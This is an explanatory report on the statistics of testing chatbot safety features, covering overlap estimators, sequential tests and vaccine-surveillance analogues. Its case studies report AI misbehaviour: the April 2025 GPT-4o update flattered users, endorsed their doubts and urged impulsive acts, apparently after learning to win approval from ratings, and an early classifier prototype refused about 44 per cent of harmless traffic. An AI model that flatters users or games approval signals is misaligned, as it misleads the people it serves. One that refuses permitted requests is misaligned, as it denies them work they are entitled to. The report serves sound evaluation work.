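With arms of equal size, the mixture adds the message 15 per cent of the time. A conversation with the message gets a weight of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, and one without it gets −0.10/0.85, or −0.12. In the ordinary comparison, the weights are 2 and −2. The new estimator compares all conversations that had the message with all that didn't, whichever arm they were in, and multiplies the difference by the 10 percentage point gap between the policies' message rates. If outcomes vary about equally with and without the message, the variance is about one-fiftieth of the ordinary comparison's.

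Jeunen proves that, after subtracting a suitable constant from every outcome, this estimator never has higher variance than the ordinary one, and has lower variance whenever the policies overlap and outcomes in the overlap vary. Trigger analysis is the special case in which two systems act identically except when the classifier fires, so outcomes where it doesn't fire get zero weight. Jeunen tested the estimator only in simulations.

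Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2025), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, illustrate this with a test of a system against itself. The developer knows the true difference is zero, but the ordinary comparison is still as noisy as in any other test, while a weighted estimate is exactly zero. Their estimators limit the size of the weights, use the other arm's data to correct the resulting bias, and reduce to the ordinary comparison when the systems have nothing in common.

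*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) chooses between two systems by comparing each with a hypothetical system halfway between them. In an experiment built from real video-recommendation logs, this method picked the wrong system no more often than existing methods that used twice as much data.

*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) also changes which actions users get. It samples an action more often when the two policies disagree more about it and when its outcome is less predictable. In simulations with 25 to 75 possible actions, it needed only 39 to 51 per cent of the traffic to match the accuracy of an evenly split, overlap-aware test, but its power was still below 40 per cent at the largest sample tried. A safety team would also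 have to change the design, because it makes 5 per cent of choices uniformly at random. This is harmless when the actions are videos, but it could send an unsafe reply to somebody in crisis.

### Whether overlap methods work for language models

For a language model, the action is usually a whole reply, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time). *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) notes that weights built from such products have very high variance for long texts. Suppose light retraining changes the log-probability of each token by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a developer reweighted old logs of 300-token replies to imitate the new model, the effective sample size would be about 5 per cent of the number of logged replies. For 1,000-token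 replies, it would be less than 0.01 per cent.

A live experiment works better because it contains replies from both models and, when the arms are equal in size, no weight can exceed 2 in absolute value. In the same example, Jeunen's estimator would roughly halve the variance at 300 tokens and cut it by about a sixth at 1,000. As replies get longer, each becomes clearly more typical of one model than the other, and the estimator approaches the ordinary comparison. Most retraining changes a model more than in this example, so the gain would usually be smaller.

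The developer also has to know the probabilities, which can be hard to compute reliably. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) reweighted logged replies to 4,961 prompts to estimate how good other systems were. One of these was a clone of the system that wrote the replies, so its weights should all have been equal. But the recomputed probabilities were so unreliable that the effective sample size was only 26 per cent of the number of logged replies. Even after they stabilised the weights, reweighting ranked only 47 per cent of pairs of systems correctly, about as well as guessing. Having each system write new replies and grading those ranked 94 per cent correctly.

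Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for short outputs, near-identical models and choices among tools. For example, *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the coach's choice of tool and style, rather than its text, as the action. The researchers capped weights at 50, which at most 0.29 per cent of them reached, and made no claim about the coach's long-run value. Sending some conversations to a more cautious model is a similar choice, so overlap methods could suit it if the routing rule is partly random and the developer logs the routing probabilities.

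Another approach is to give the models being compared the same random numbers. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token, so even two identical models will usually write different replies. If they share the random numbers, models with the same token probabilities will write the same text. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) found that on standard test questions, this reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent for similar models, but by almost nothing for very different ones. These tests were offline, but a developer could use the same method for silent logging in a live test. The other model would write a hidden reply with the same random numbers, and the developer would count a trigger only when the two replies differed. After substantial retraining, though, almost every long reply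 would differ somewhere.

### Whether the rest of the traffic really stays the same

When a safeguard is a separate classifier, most traffic is unaffected because users get the reply they would have got anyway, perhaps slightly later, unless the classifier fires. Retraining the model can also change its replies to unrelated requests. For example, a model trained to answer distressed people more gently may also become warmer, wordier or quicker to refuse when somebody asks about tax. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users on many subjects.

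Tiny changes of this kind can outweigh the intended effect. Suppose retraining raises the quality score by 0.05 standard deviations in the 0.2 per cent of conversations it was meant for, and lowers it by 0.001 in all the others. Each of the other conversations loses a fiftieth of what a targeted one gains, but there are 499 times as many of them, so the net loss is about nine times the benefit that trigger analysis would show.

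The developer can test the other conversations for a change, but this test has the same lack of power that led to trigger analysis. With the 3.1 million conversations per arm from the first example, the smallest shift it could reliably detect is about 0.0022 standard deviations, more than twice the shift in this example. Detecting the 0.001 shift would take about 16 million conversations per arm. A shift of 0.0001 would be enough to cancel the benefit, and detecting it would take about 1.6 billion per arm. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their own check also has little power to detect small biases.

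The developer can still claim an effect on the targeted conversations, because that claim doesn't depend on other conversations. If it wants to claim a benefit for the whole product, it should add a separate interval for the rest of the traffic, even if that interval is wide. It can also look for likely side effects directly, because a change in refusals or reply length is much easier to detect than its small effect on an overall score. If the developer has retrained the model many times, it can estimate from those experiments how much the supposedly unaffected part usually moves, as Deng and colleagues did at Airbnb, and widen its interval to match.

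### Exposure, unsafe response and consequence

A harm rate also splits into factors that multiply:

harm per turn = share of turns that expose the model to the risk × share of those that get an unsafe reply × share of unsafe replies that lead to harm

Most safeguards are designed to change the middle factor, while news and seasons mostly change the first. Suppose 50 turns in every 100,000 concern self-harm and 10 per cent of the replies are unsafe, which gives 5 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns. A safeguard then reduces the unsafe share to 7.4 per cent in the same month that a celebrity's death raises exposure by 40 per cent. The overall rate rises slightly to 5.2, even though the safeguard has prevented about a quarter of the unsafe replies. Dividing the number of unsafe replies by exposure shows the improvement.

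In a randomised experiment this division helps much less, because events in the news affect both arms. The division removes only the chance difference in how many risky turns each arm receives. If turns are independent and 10 per cent of risky turns get an unsafe reply, the variance falls by 10 per cent.

The intervention can also change exposure. A warmer model may encourage more people to talk about self-harm. If risky turns rise from 50 to 65 per 100,000 while the share of those turns that get an unsafe reply falls from 10 to 8 per cent, unsafe replies still rise from 5 to 5.2 per 100,000 turns. The unsafe share can also fall without any reply getting safer if the additional conversations are milder. Developers should therefore report exposure, the unsafe share and their product. In an experiment, they can also start the comparison at each user's first risky message, as in trigger analysis.

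### When an intermediate measure can stand in for harm

Companies rarely see the consequences of a reply, so they mostly use the unsafe-reply rate as a proxy for them. A correlation between the two is not enough to justify this. Suppose people who receive a helpline number in an otherwise caring reply tend to do well. If a company then trains its model to give the number at once and end the conversation, more replies will contain the number, but people may feel dismissed and do worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a proxy that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse.

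By a strict standard that goes back to the statistician Ross Prentice, a proxy is valid only if, once we know its value and the relevant facts about the case, knowing which system produced the reply doesn't help us predict the outcome any better. The helpline number fails this test because it predicts different outcomes under the old and new models.

Landesberg and Narayan use a weaker condition that a developer can check. They first use a small sample with known outcomes to learn how to predict the outcome from the proxy. For each new system, they collect another small sample and test whether the predictions are right on average. In their benchmark, a calibration learned on one system passed for three others but failed for one designed to be unhelpful, whose replies scored 0.31 lower than predicted on average. The "outcome" was the verdict of a stronger model, GPT-5, so the test shows that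 a cheaper grader can stand in for a more expensive one. It doesn't show that either can predict what happens to people. The test can also miss errors that cancel out, such as predictions that are too high for teenagers and too low for adults.

This check also needs a very large sample when the consequence is rare. If 1 in 1,000 people who have a risky conversation is later injured, the developer needs outcomes for about 785,000 people who had such conversations to detect a 10 per cent error in the predicted rate.

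Online companies can also judge a proxy by its record in past experiments. Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues did this at ShareChat in *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024). They counted how often each metric moved significantly when nothing had changed, how often it missed a substantial change, and how often it moved significantly in the wrong direction. Three metrics, including time spent on the platform, never made the last error. Using a set of such metrics, with a stricter significance threshold to allow for the extra tests, cut the required sample size by a factor of 3.5.

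ShareChat could do this because it had many experiments in which it knew which version was better for its main goal. A chatbot company has few, if any, experiments with a known effect on injuries. By the rule of three, even a proxy that had never moved in the wrong direction in 60 experiments could still do so 5 per cent of the time. A proxy may also stop working when the goal changes. More time spent may be good for a video platform, but with a chatbot it could be a sign of the emotional reliance that a safeguard is supposed to reduce.

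## Testing repeatedly as data arrive

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that the developer looks at the results once, when the experiment ends. Most developers who change how a chatbot answers people in crisis would not wait that long, because they want to know within days if the change makes replies worse. But an ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the developer runs it once. With ten equally spaced checks, a test meant to give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gives one about 19 per cent of the time.

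If the safeguard does nothing, the difference between the arms still fluctuates as data arrive, and each check is another chance for it to exceed 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Ten independent checks would produce at least one false positive 40 per cent of the time. The actual rate is lower because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. It is 8 per cent for two checks, 14 per cent for five and 25 per cent for twenty. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh point out in *Always Valid Inference* (2015) that somebody who keeps checking until a result is significant is certain to get one eventually, even if the safeguard does nothing.

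Statisticians described the problem with repeated testing in the 1960s, but online companies often still monitor experiments with methods that assume a fixed sample size, according to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018). A sequential test stays valid under repeated checks because it requires stronger evidence at each check than a fixed-sample test would.

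### Boundaries for planned checks

Group sequential tests come from medical trials, where data arrive in batches. The developer plans a maximum sample and uses a stricter threshold than 1.96 standard errors at some or all of the checks. Two classic versions differ in how they spread the strictness. For ten equally spaced checks and a two-sided 5 per cent test, the thresholds at check k are:

Pocock: 2.56 standard errors at every check

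O'Brien–Fleming: 2.09 × √(10/k) standard errors

The O'Brien–Fleming threshold starts at 6.6, falls to 2.95 by the fifth check and ends at 2.09, close to the ordinary 1.96. An experiment that uses it will stop early only for a very large effect, but the final test loses very little power. To detect a 10 per cent fall in a rare harm with 80 per cent power, a single test needs about 1,490 events in the control arm. Ten checks raise the maximum to about 1,550 with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds and about 1,940 with Pocock's.

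Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, removes the need to fix the number and timing of the checks. The developer chooses a rule for how much of the 5 per cent error rate ("alpha") the test may have used by each stage, for example:

error rate used so far = 0.05 × t²

Here t is the share of the planned data that has arrived. A check at a quarter of the data may use a 0.3 per cent probability of a false positive, and a second check at the halfway point may bring the total to 1.25 per cent. Software then sets the threshold for each check so that the probability of a useless safeguard first crossing it at that check equals the amount the check adds to the total. If a developer skips a check, the amount it would have added remains available for later checks.

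This method works less well when the sample size differs from the planned maximum. In simulations for Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, the false positive rate rose to 7 or 8 per cent when experiments ran well past the planned size. When experiments ended a third short of that size, power dropped from 90 to 83 per cent with the rule above, and from 93 to 72 per cent with a rule that used t³, which saves more of the error rate for the end.

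For a rare harm, the developer can mostly avoid this problem by planning the experiment's length in events instead of turns. The number of events needed doesn't depend on the base rate, so t can be the number of events observed divided by the number planned. If the base rate is half what the developer expected, the experiment takes twice as long, but the thresholds remain correct.

### Results that stay valid at any time

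Johari and colleagues wanted a p-value that people could watch on a dashboard and act on at any time. They call a p-value "always valid" if a change that has no effect produces a value below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time, whatever rule the user follows for stopping the test.

Their method is the mixture sequential probability ratio test. After each batch of data it compares how well two hypotheses predict the observed difference D between the arms. One is that the true effect is zero, and the other is a mixture of possible effects, usually a bell curve around zero with variance τ². If V is the squared standard error of D, the ratio is:

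Λ = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ²D² / (2V(V + τ²)))

The test rejects the hypothesis of no effect when Λ reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the largest Λ so far, or 1 if Λ has never exceeded 1.

To see why the threshold is 20, imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and whose fortune always equals Λ. If the safeguard does nothing, the game is fair, so the average fortune stays at £1 however long people play and however they decide to stop. If more than one gambler in 20 reached £20 and stopped, the average would exceed £1, so the chance of Λ ever reaching 20 in a fair game is at most 5 per cent.

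This protection makes it considerably harder to reach significance. In the earlier example of weekly chatbot use, covariate adjustment gave a difference of −1.9 minutes with a standard error of 0.71. An ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.007. If the developer had set τ at 2 minutes, Λ would be about 8.0 and the always-valid p-value about 0.12. The choice of τ need not be precise. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a value wrong by a factor of 10 lengthened the average test by less than 5 per cent, though a value wrong by a factor of 1,000 doubled it.

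A confidence sequence does the same for intervals. The developer computes a new interval after each observation, and with 95 per cent probability every interval in the whole series contains the true value. Howard and colleagues give several formulas. One of them, applied to the difference between two arms, is:

half-width = standard error × √((1 + 1/r) × ln((1 + r) / 0.05²))

r is the amount of data so far divided by an amount the developer picks in advance to tune the interval. An ordinary interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This one extends 3.7 when r is 1, 3.0 when r is 8 and 3.3 when r is 100. If r equals τ²/V, the interval excludes zero exactly when Λ is above 20, so the two methods are the same test in different forms. In the example, the interval runs from 4.1 minutes less use to 0.3 minutes more.

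### What the flexibility costs

Spotify compared the sequential methods by simulating 100,000 experiments with 500 users per group, a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations and a one-sided 5 per cent test. A single test at the end would have had about 94 per cent power. The table shows each method's power when its settings matched the true sample size or effect.

| Method | 14 checks | 56 checks | 500 checks |
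|---|---|---|---|
| Group sequential (t² rule) | 90% | 89% | – |
| Mixture sequential probability ratio test | 72% | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence sequence | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| Ordinary test, 5 per cent divided by the number of checks | 75% | 62% | 40% |

With 14 checks, the crude method in the last row did better than both always-valid methods. By the end, the always-valid methods had used only 1 or 2 percentage points of their 5 per cent error rate, because they reserve some for data that might still arrive. Spotify estimates that group sequential tests need a few per cent more data, but warns that always-valid intervals can require 50 per cent more.

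Johari and colleagues instead used more than 40,000 real experiments from a commercial platform. They compared how long their sequential test would have run with how long a fixed-size test would have run if its planner had known the exact size of the effect. The sequential test sometimes finished sooner but could also take two to three times as long. When they assumed that the planner had misjudged the effect by 30 to 50 per cent, the sequential test usually needed much less data than the fixed-size one.

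Each comparison favours its publisher's own method. Spotify uses group sequential tests, and the three people who wrote *Always Valid Inference* had all worked for or advised Optimizely, a company that popularised the mixture test. But the results are compatible. A developer who can predict the size of the experiment gets more power from a group sequential test, while one who can't, or who wants to monitor without an end date, needs an always-valid test and has to accept its lower power.

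### Counting rare harms one event at a time

When a harm is rare, the developer can update the test after every event. If the arms are equal in size and the safeguard has no effect, each event is equally likely to occur in either arm, as in the exact test described earlier. If the new system doubles the rate of harm, each event has a two-in-three chance of occurring in the treatment arm. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares these two hypotheses.

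The ratio starts at 1. An event in the treatment arm multiplies it by (2/3)/(1/2), or 1.33, and an event in the control arm multiplies it by (1/3)/(1/2), or 0.67. For a one-sided 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power, the test ends in favour of a doubling when the ratio reaches 0.80/0.05 = 16, and in favour of no doubling when it falls to 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Ten events in a row in the treatment arm are enough to take the ratio from 1 past 16.

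Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the test's average length easy to calculate. Each event in the treatment arm adds 0.288 and each event in the control arm subtracts 0.405. If the harm has doubled, the average step is 2/3 × 0.288 − 1/3 × 0.405 = 0.0566. The total ends at the upper threshold (2.77) in 80 per cent of experiments and at the lower one (−1.56) in the other 20, so its average final value is 1.91. Dividing 1.91 by 0.0566 shows that the test takes about 34 events on average, counting both arms.

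For a 10 per cent fall, 47.4 per cent of events are in the treatment arm instead of 50. The average step shrinks to 0.0014, and the test needs about 1,400 events on average. The next table gives these averages for several effects, along with the turns needed at a base rate of 5 per 100,000. All the averages are slightly too low, because the total moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold.

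| True effect on the harm | Events for a single test at the end | Events for Wald's test, on average | Graded turns per arm for Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripling | 23 | 15 | 73,000 |
| Doubling | 54 | 34 | 220,000 |
| Halving | 54 | 34 | 450,000 |
| 25 per cent fall | 300 | 190 | 2.1 million |
| 10 per cent fall | 2,200 | 1,400 | 14.5 million |

Checking after every event reduces the data needed by 35 to 40 per cent in every row, but the differences between rows remain large. A developer with a few hundred thousand graded turns can catch a launch that doubles the harm, and would need about 65 times as many to show a 10 per cent improvement.

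A developer can watch for harm without weakening the test for a benefit, because stopping early when the treatment arm looks worse can't lead to a false claim that it is better. The developer can therefore run a sequential test for an increase throughout, and test once for a decrease at the planned end with the full 5 per cent error rate.

The coin-toss argument assumes the events are independent. If one user in the treatment arm received ten unsafe replies in a row, Wald's test would signal a doubling based on that user alone. Counting only each user's first event prevents this.

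### How vaccine safety monitoring does it

Public health agencies have used such tests for nearly two decades to watch for rare side effects of vaccines. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations sponsored by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), analyses new medical records every week.

Wald's test requires choosing one particular increase to look for, and its results depend heavily on the choice. The Datalink instead uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which at each check uses whatever increase best fits the data. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the formula for comparing c observed events with the number μ expected from historical rates:

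log-likelihood ratio = (μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ)

The test applies only when c is greater than μ, so it can detect a new danger but not a benefit. It signals when the ratio crosses a threshold that depends on the planned length of monitoring. If monitoring continues until 20 events would normally have occurred, the threshold is 3.63. The test then has a 92 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the event rate, but only a 45 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent increase. When it detects a doubling, it signals on average after about 14 events, by which time about 7 would normally have occurred.

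With this threshold, a single event can trigger a signal if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva found that requiring at least three events before any signal raises the power to detect a doubling to 94 per cent and makes signals slightly earlier on average. Ruling out signals from the first two events allows a lower threshold from the third event onward.

In 2007 the Datalink began monitoring a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. MDedge, a medical news service, reports that the count of seizures first crossed the threshold in the week of 11 February 2007. After 25,779 doses, 59 young children had had a seizure within 42 days of vaccination, when 38 were expected. The formula above gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 5.0, which is higher than any of Kulldorff and Silva's thresholds for a 5 per cent error rate (2.9 to 4.3).

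The signal led to further study, and in February 2008 the investigators told the CDC's vaccine advisers that the risk of fever-related seizures was roughly twice as high with the combined vaccine. The advisers then withdrew their preference for it. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* gives the final result from 83,107 children who received the combined vaccine and 376,354 who received separate injections on the same day. Seizures 7 to 10 days after vaccination were 1.98 times as common with the combined vaccine (95 per cent interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional fever-related seizure for every 2,300 doses.

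This method's weak point is its historical comparison. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's approach on two whooping cough vaccines. The older vaccine, which earlier studies had linked to more seizures, appeared to cause fewer. Recorded seizure rates had been changing substantially, probably because the participating organisations were collecting more data. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it compared a new model with last year's unsafe-reply rate instead of with a control arm running at the same time.

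Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, checked their historical comparison by monitoring colonic diverticulitis, a bowel condition that vaccines should not affect, alongside heart inflammation and severe allergic reactions. They found no signal for diverticulitis, so a general change in medical record-keeping is a less likely explanation for the other results. A developer could likewise monitor a kind of reply that should not change with the new model.

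### Labels that arrive late or change

In Korea, insurance claims can take three to six months or more to become available. Jeong and colleagues therefore multiplied the expected number of events by the share of claims that would normally have arrived by each check. Without that correction, missing claims would have made the vaccines look safer than they were.

Waiting for people to confirm an automated grader's flags causes similar delays. In a randomised experiment, equal delays in both arms only slow the test. But suppose replies in the treatment arm are more often borderline and take clinicians three weeks to settle instead of two. If the developer counts unsettled replies as harmless, the treatment arm will look safer at every check. It would be better to leave out all replies from the last four weeks in both arms.

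*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most of these methods assume that data used in one check will not change later. A developer who regrades old replies between checks, or lets clinicians reverse earlier decisions, changes the labels and breaks that assumption.

Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* reports that standard sequential tests can also give too many false positives with open-ended metrics, which keep accumulating while a user is in the experiment. For example, a user's total time in the chatbot since joining changes between checks. To keep each value fixed, analysts can measure every user over the same period, such as their first seven days, and include each user only once that period is over.

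### Watching several metrics at once

A sequential test corrects for checking one metric repeatedly, but not for monitoring many metrics. If a developer monitors 20 independent kinds of misbehaviour, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a harmless change has a 64 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Jeong and colleagues did not correct for testing many combinations of age group, vaccine type and dose, and they describe their signals as hypotheses to investigate.

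Johari and colleagues prove that the Bonferroni method, the simplest correction for testing several metrics, works with always-valid p-values no matter how the user decides when to stop. With 20 metrics, each metric's p-value must be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so Λ has to reach 400 instead of 20. In Wald's test, the same correction raises the average number of events needed to detect a doubling from 34 to about 76.

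The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which may suit a team that investigates every alarm anyway. Johari and colleagues show that its usual form can exceed the limit if the decision to stop depends on the p-values themselves. A stricter form is safe. For m metrics, it finds the largest number j for which the j-th smallest p-value is no greater than:

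0.05 × j / (m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m))

It then classifies the j metrics with the smallest p-values as showing an effect. With 20 metrics, this is more lenient than Bonferroni only if at least four of them show an effect.

### Estimates after an early stop

A test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough tends to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect. Low power also exaggerates significant results, but here the exaggeration comes from when the test stops. For example, if Wald's test for a doubling signals at the 20th event, 16 events must have fallen in the treatment arm and 4 in the control arm, which gives an estimated fourfold increase even if the true rate has only doubled. A signal at the 34th event requires a split of 24 to 10, which gives an estimated 2.4-fold increase.

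The Korean data show this in practice. Jeong and colleagues report estimates both at the time of each signal and at the end of the study, and the estimate fell in 16 of the 21 groups that produced a signal. For heart inflammation after a second dose of an mRNA vaccine at ages 18 to 39, the estimated risk was 9.3 times the normal rate at the time of the signal, based on 7 cases, and 5.8 times by the end, based on 115. Some of the first estimates were hardly usable, including a 900-fold increase in severe allergic reactions that later became 41-fold. Part of the change may have other causes, such as doctors diagnosing heart inflammation more readily after reports from abroad.

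An interval from a confidence sequence contains the true value at least 95 per cent of the time even when the experiment stops early, so a developer should publish that interval as well as the estimate. Fresh data give a better estimate of the effect's size. The vaccine investigators kept monitoring until they had about twice as many doses as in their first report, but such follow-up is not routine. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 vaccine monitoring studies, found that two-thirds did not report a more rigorous study of their signals.

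A developer who finds that an intervention probably increases harm can't ethically keep exposing users to it just to get a precise estimate. Replaying past conversations could supply more cases without exposing anyone else. If early results instead suggest a benefit, the developer can give the safeguard to nearly everyone and keep a small control group for longer.

### Adding covariate adjustment

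Developers can combine sequential tests with CUPED and similar methods. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces confidence sequences whose width depends on the variance of the data, so removing variance narrows them as it does ordinary intervals. These sequences also work with more elaborate adjusted estimates. Choosing the adjustment factor θ from old logs before the experiment is safest, because re-estimating it at each check would change the adjusted values of users the test has already counted.

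For common side effects, adjustment can offset most of the precision lost to continuous monitoring. At its narrowest, the confidence sequence described earlier is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval. If adjustment halves the variance, the sequence becomes 29 per cent narrower, or about 1.09 times as wide as the unadjusted ordinary interval. Spotify warns that an always-valid test can cancel all the power gained from variance reduction.

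Adjusting for past behaviour adds almost no precision when measuring rare harms, because past behaviour explains almost none of their variance. The new confidence sequences are approximations that need a reasonably large sample before monitoring starts, so a developer should use the exact coin-toss calculation for the first few dozen unsafe replies.

### Continuous monitoring of AI systems

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to deployed AI. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a technique called prediction-powered risk monitoring, which combines many automatic labels with a few correct ones. It maintains a lower bound, valid at every moment, on the system's current rate of harm. When the bound rises above the rate the developer will accept, the developer can conclude that the system has become more dangerous, with a known limit on the chance of a false alarm. As in prediction-powered inference,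 the automatic labels probably help much less when the harm is so rare that most of the grader's flags are false.

The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) checks a single output while the model is still writing it. It computes a safety score after each step and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The system can then stop writing, pass the text to a stronger checker or ask a person to review it. A long reply gives the score more chances to fall below the threshold by chance, just as a long experiment gives an ordinary test more chances to look significant. The developer therefore has to set the threshold based on the error rate over whole replies, not single steps.

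## What live experiments on safety features have shown

Companies have published few randomised tests of safeguards in AI products, and the reports often omit the sample size or confidence interval. One of the most complete accounts of a live safety experiment comes from a social network, where the harmful behaviour was common and the company could count it directly.

### A prompt before an offensive reply

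In early 2021 Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the experiment, which ran for six weeks and enrolled 219,052 users. A classifier scored each English reply when a user tried to post it. The first time a user's reply scored above a threshold for offensiveness, Twitter randomly assigned that user to a treatment arm, where the prompt appeared, or a control arm, where it didn't. Prompted users could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged. Only users whose replies scored above the threshold entered the experiment, so its design had the advantages of trigger analysis.

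Users in the treatment arm posted an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, compared with 6.20 in the control arm, a fall of 6.4 per cent (95 per cent interval about 4 to 9 per cent). Total replies rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 per cent, and the interval for that change rules out a fall of more than about 1 per cent. Twitter could therefore say with some confidence that the prompt had not led people to withdraw from conversations.

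The control arm produced about 680,000 offensive replies, but a small number of users wrote a large share of them. The variance of the count per user was 54 times what it would have been if the replies were independent, so the 680,000 replies carried about as much information as 12,500 independent events. That was enough to detect a fall of 3.4 per cent with 80 per cent power. A company whose chatbot gives 5 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns would have to grade 250 million turns in each arm to collect 12,500 events.

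Twitter used the same classifier to trigger the prompt and to count offensive replies. Before the experiment, people labelled 1,929 replies that had scored above the threshold and judged 95 per cent of them toxic. But the prompt gave users a reason to change how they wrote. Katsaros and colleagues read 100 edited replies and found that 37 had become less offensive, while in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. If the classifier missed disguised words, the count would fall even though those replies were just as offensive. Users edited only 22 per cent of prompted replies, so edits that disguised swear words could explain about 0.08 of the fall of 0.40 replies per user. Some users may also have learnt to disguise swear words before trying to post, which would add to the error.

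The effect may also change over time. Users cancelled 11 per cent of their replies the first time they saw the prompt, and became more likely to post their replies unchanged each time it reappeared. But 13 per cent fewer people in the treatment arm wrote a fifth offensive reply, so the prompt seems to have changed some people's later behaviour. Twitter could have tested whether that lasted by keeping a holdback, a random group that stays without a feature after everyone else has received it.

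### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Twitter counted the behaviour it wanted to reduce. OpenAI's live test of a new model in April 2025 did not measure sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the model, then withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

The model was an update to GPT-4o, then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

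Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions. These tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and they seemed to show that people liked the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and no evaluation used in launch decisions measured it.

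OpenAI relied on the positive numbers over the testers' impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

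OpenAI's account does not give the number of users in the A/B tests, the size of any difference or a confidence interval, so outsiders can't calculate the tests' power. Low power was not the main problem, though, because if users really did prefer the more flattering model, a test with a hundred times as many people would have shown this more clearly and made the case for launching it look stronger.

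The training made the ratings an even worse guide. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped weaken the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then judged the model partly by the same kind of rating in its A/B tests, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well. Usage data may have had a similar flaw, since people may return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them. The Decoder, citing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's most important measures of success.

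A small test could have been enough with the right metric. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 later in 2025, it did measure sycophancy in live traffic. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paid ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. By the formula for rare events, a developer needs only about 22 sycophantic replies in the control arm to detect a 69 per cent fall, provided that the replies come from different users and the grader makes no mistakes. However, the tests compared two whole models, so they don't show which change to the training caused the fall.

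OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also decided to add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations. It is less clear how much weight testers' impressions deserve, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had doubts about half of all updates, one more doubt would mean little. In this case, though, their doubts would have been easy to check, because grading a few hundred replies could have shown whether they had noticed something real.

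### Extra refusals caused by classifiers

Safeguards can also refuse harmless requests, which is one of their easiest drawbacks to measure. Anthropic has measured it for classifiers that screen users' messages and the replies of its model, Claude, for help with making weapons. An early prototype was far too strict and refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an improved version of their classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic reported in its announcement, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), that the increase was not statistically significant.

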